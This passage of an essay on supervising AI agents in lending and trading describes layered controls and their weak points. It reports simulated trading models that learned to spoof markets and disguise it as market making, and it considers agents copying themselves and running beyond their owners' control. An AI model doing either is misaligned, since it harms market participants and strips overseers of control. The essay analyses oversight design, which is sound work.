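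The controls beside a model run in the same software environment as the model, so they can slow it down or isolate it within milliseconds. They send signals to the firm-level layer, which combines these with facts about the business and can restrict many models at once. Regulators' agents receive anonymised totals from many firms, add public market data and search for unusual patterns.

A regulator could also send firms a compulsory update, such as a new limit on bias, which each firm's system would turn into checks and pass down to its models. Kurshan and colleagues imagine libraries of ready-made controls for particular laws, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender could replace one control when a law changes, without rebuilding the model.

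The change to Regulation B shows a drawback of this modular design. If every lender had run a standard control for the effects test, one update in July 2026 could have switched it off everywhere. Such an update would have been lawful, and the design is meant to allow it, but lenders that now choose to test for gaps might have stopped without anyone deciding to.

Anonymised totals also limit what regulators' agents can find. The agents could see that many lenders have similar approval gaps, but to count the people refused by every lender, the regulator would need a coded identity for each applicant that stayed the same across lenders.

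### What the spoofing case demonstrates

The proposal's case study is spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders it plans to cancel. Kurshan and colleagues draw on earlier simulations by several research groups. In one, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as market making, the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell. In another, a program trained by trial and error to maximise profit discovered spoofing on its own, as long as it could place and cancel orders.

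Researchers also found ways to reduce spoofing. One group trained a second model to detect it and set that model against the first, which eventually became an honest market maker because nothing else escaped detection. Another group gave its trading program feedback that discouraged sequences of actions resembling known forms of spoofing, and spoofing became much less common.

Both remedies act on a single trader, so they are evidence only for the first layer. Kurshan and colleagues suggest that a firm could use a similar detector on all its orders combined, and that a regulator could use one on orders from many firms. Nobody has tested those versions or run the layers together. The paper's abstract describes the case as showing how layered controls isolate harmful behaviour in real time, which is more than the simulations support.

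The upper layers would be needed to catch a scheme that the first layer misses. Suppose agents at three firms each place an order to sell 5,000 shares, cancel it a second later and gain nothing. The price dips, and an agent at a fourth firm buys. Each of the first three firms sees only its own cancelled order, and the fourth sees an ordinary purchase. Someone with all the records could see the connection, especially if the same sequence happened every day.

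Share trading is an easy case for this kind of supervision because an exchange already sees every order on its own market, and US regulators collect order records from across the stock markets. No such combined record exists for loan applications, so a regulator would have to create one before its agents could search it.

### Who would share, pay and control the system

Firms have little reason to send regulators evidence against themselves. Suppose a lender discovers an unlawful approval gap that would cost $5 million to fix. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out, orders the same fix and adds a $20 million fine. Silence then costs $2.5 million on average, half the cost of reporting. Reporting becomes cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. Regulators' agents could raise that chance, but not if lenders decide what data to send. Reid and colleagues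 similarly want participation agreements for shared marketplaces to make sharing monitoring data compulsory.

Privacy protection makes the data less useful, especially data from small lenders. If firms protected their totals with differential privacy, as Kurshan and colleagues suggest, a fairly strict setting (an ε of 0.1) would typically shift a count by about 14. That error hardly matters for a large lender that refuses 2,500 of 10,000 applicants from one group, but it makes the figure useless for a small lender that refuses 10 of 40. The regulator could combine many small lenders into one total, but then it would not know which of them to investigate.

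A company that runs a shared platform may also have its own interests. Suppose an online marketplace takes a 10% commission and the sellers' agents tacitly collude. If prices rise by 10% and unit sales fall by 3%, the marketplace earns nearly 7% more in commission, so it has a financial reason not to look hard for collusion. Its customers may find it hard to leave. Reid and colleagues warn that competing suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, and that systems for identifying agents are vulnerable to vendor lock-in, where switching to another supplier becomes too costly.

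Reid and colleagues describe a further risk, substrate capture, in which some agents gain more and more influence over the shared environment. For example, agents with good reputations attract more business, which improves their reputations further, even if newer agents are just as good. A rule requiring lenders to use only agents with long records would have this effect.

Monitoring would cost small lenders more per application. If the controls cost $2 million a year, a lender with a million applications pays $2 for each, while one with 10,000 pays $200. Regulators could exempt small lenders, much as SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at large banks. But if 500 exempt lenders all used the same supplier's agent, together they could affect as many people as a large bank. Making the supplier responsible for monitoring would cover them all and spread the cost, although a bank regulator may have little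 authority over a software company.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that governing agents requires deep technical expertise and heavy investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

A regulator's agent that can send compulsory updates would be an obvious target. An attacker who controlled it could raise the permitted approval gap from 5 percentage points to 50, and monitors at every lender would stop raising alerts. The attacker could also lower the limit to almost zero and halt lending across the country.

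The independent monitoring hierarchies that Kurshan and colleagues propose would make such a takeover harder, but separating the power to read data from the power to issue updates would help more. Regulators' agents could search the data and raise alarms, but only officials could issue updates, which would require two signatures and take effect after several days. Lenders could use the delay to test an update on past cases and object if the results looked wrong. Regulators could no longer change every lender's controls within minutes, but few problems in lending require that. The delay would do more harm in fast-moving markets, so regulators there might keep a narrow emergency power to pause trading.

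### Risks that no existing actor can reach

Even this system would depend on licensed firms that a regulator can compel. Reid and colleagues find the largest gaps in open environments, where agents interact with unknown parties without common rules. They identify several problems that no single organisation could solve, including some that a group of volunteers could not solve either.

Technical standards for proving which person or firm is behind an agent already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Website security certificates had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free service, made them nearly universal. Nobody has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. Credentials are also difficult to cancel, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on them. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem, but they suit agents doing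 short tasks better than agents that run for months.

Reputation means little without reliable identities, because one agent can register under many names and praise itself. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each. If a lender's agent chose suppliers by counting good reviews, Company Y might have gained its place in the directory through reviews it wrote itself.

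Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms is a legal problem as well as a technical one. The operators have no forum for agreeing on a halt, and an operator that triggered one might be liable for the business it interrupted. No platform can monitor the whole population of agents either, so a group of them could accumulate resources or abilities unnoticed. In the worst case that Reid and colleagues consider, agents copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and keep running after their owner believes they have stopped. The owner might still be responsible for the agents' actions but could no longer control them.

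Some gaps exist even where every firm has a regulator. Companies tend to discover incidents internally and keep them quiet, so other companies repeat them. And if many reasonable actions combine to cause harm, the victim may have nobody to sue. Reid and colleagues identify these gaps but don't measure how much harm they cause, and they leave the remedies to lawmakers and legal scholars.

Banking regulators can close part of the gap, because a lender needs a licence. They could require lenders to use only agents with a verified owner, and to pass that condition on to suppliers by contract. The rule would bind X directly, and Y and Z through X's contracts. It would not cover a personal agent that the courier downloads to fill in loan applications, and that agent could send the same mistaken income figure to every lender in the country.
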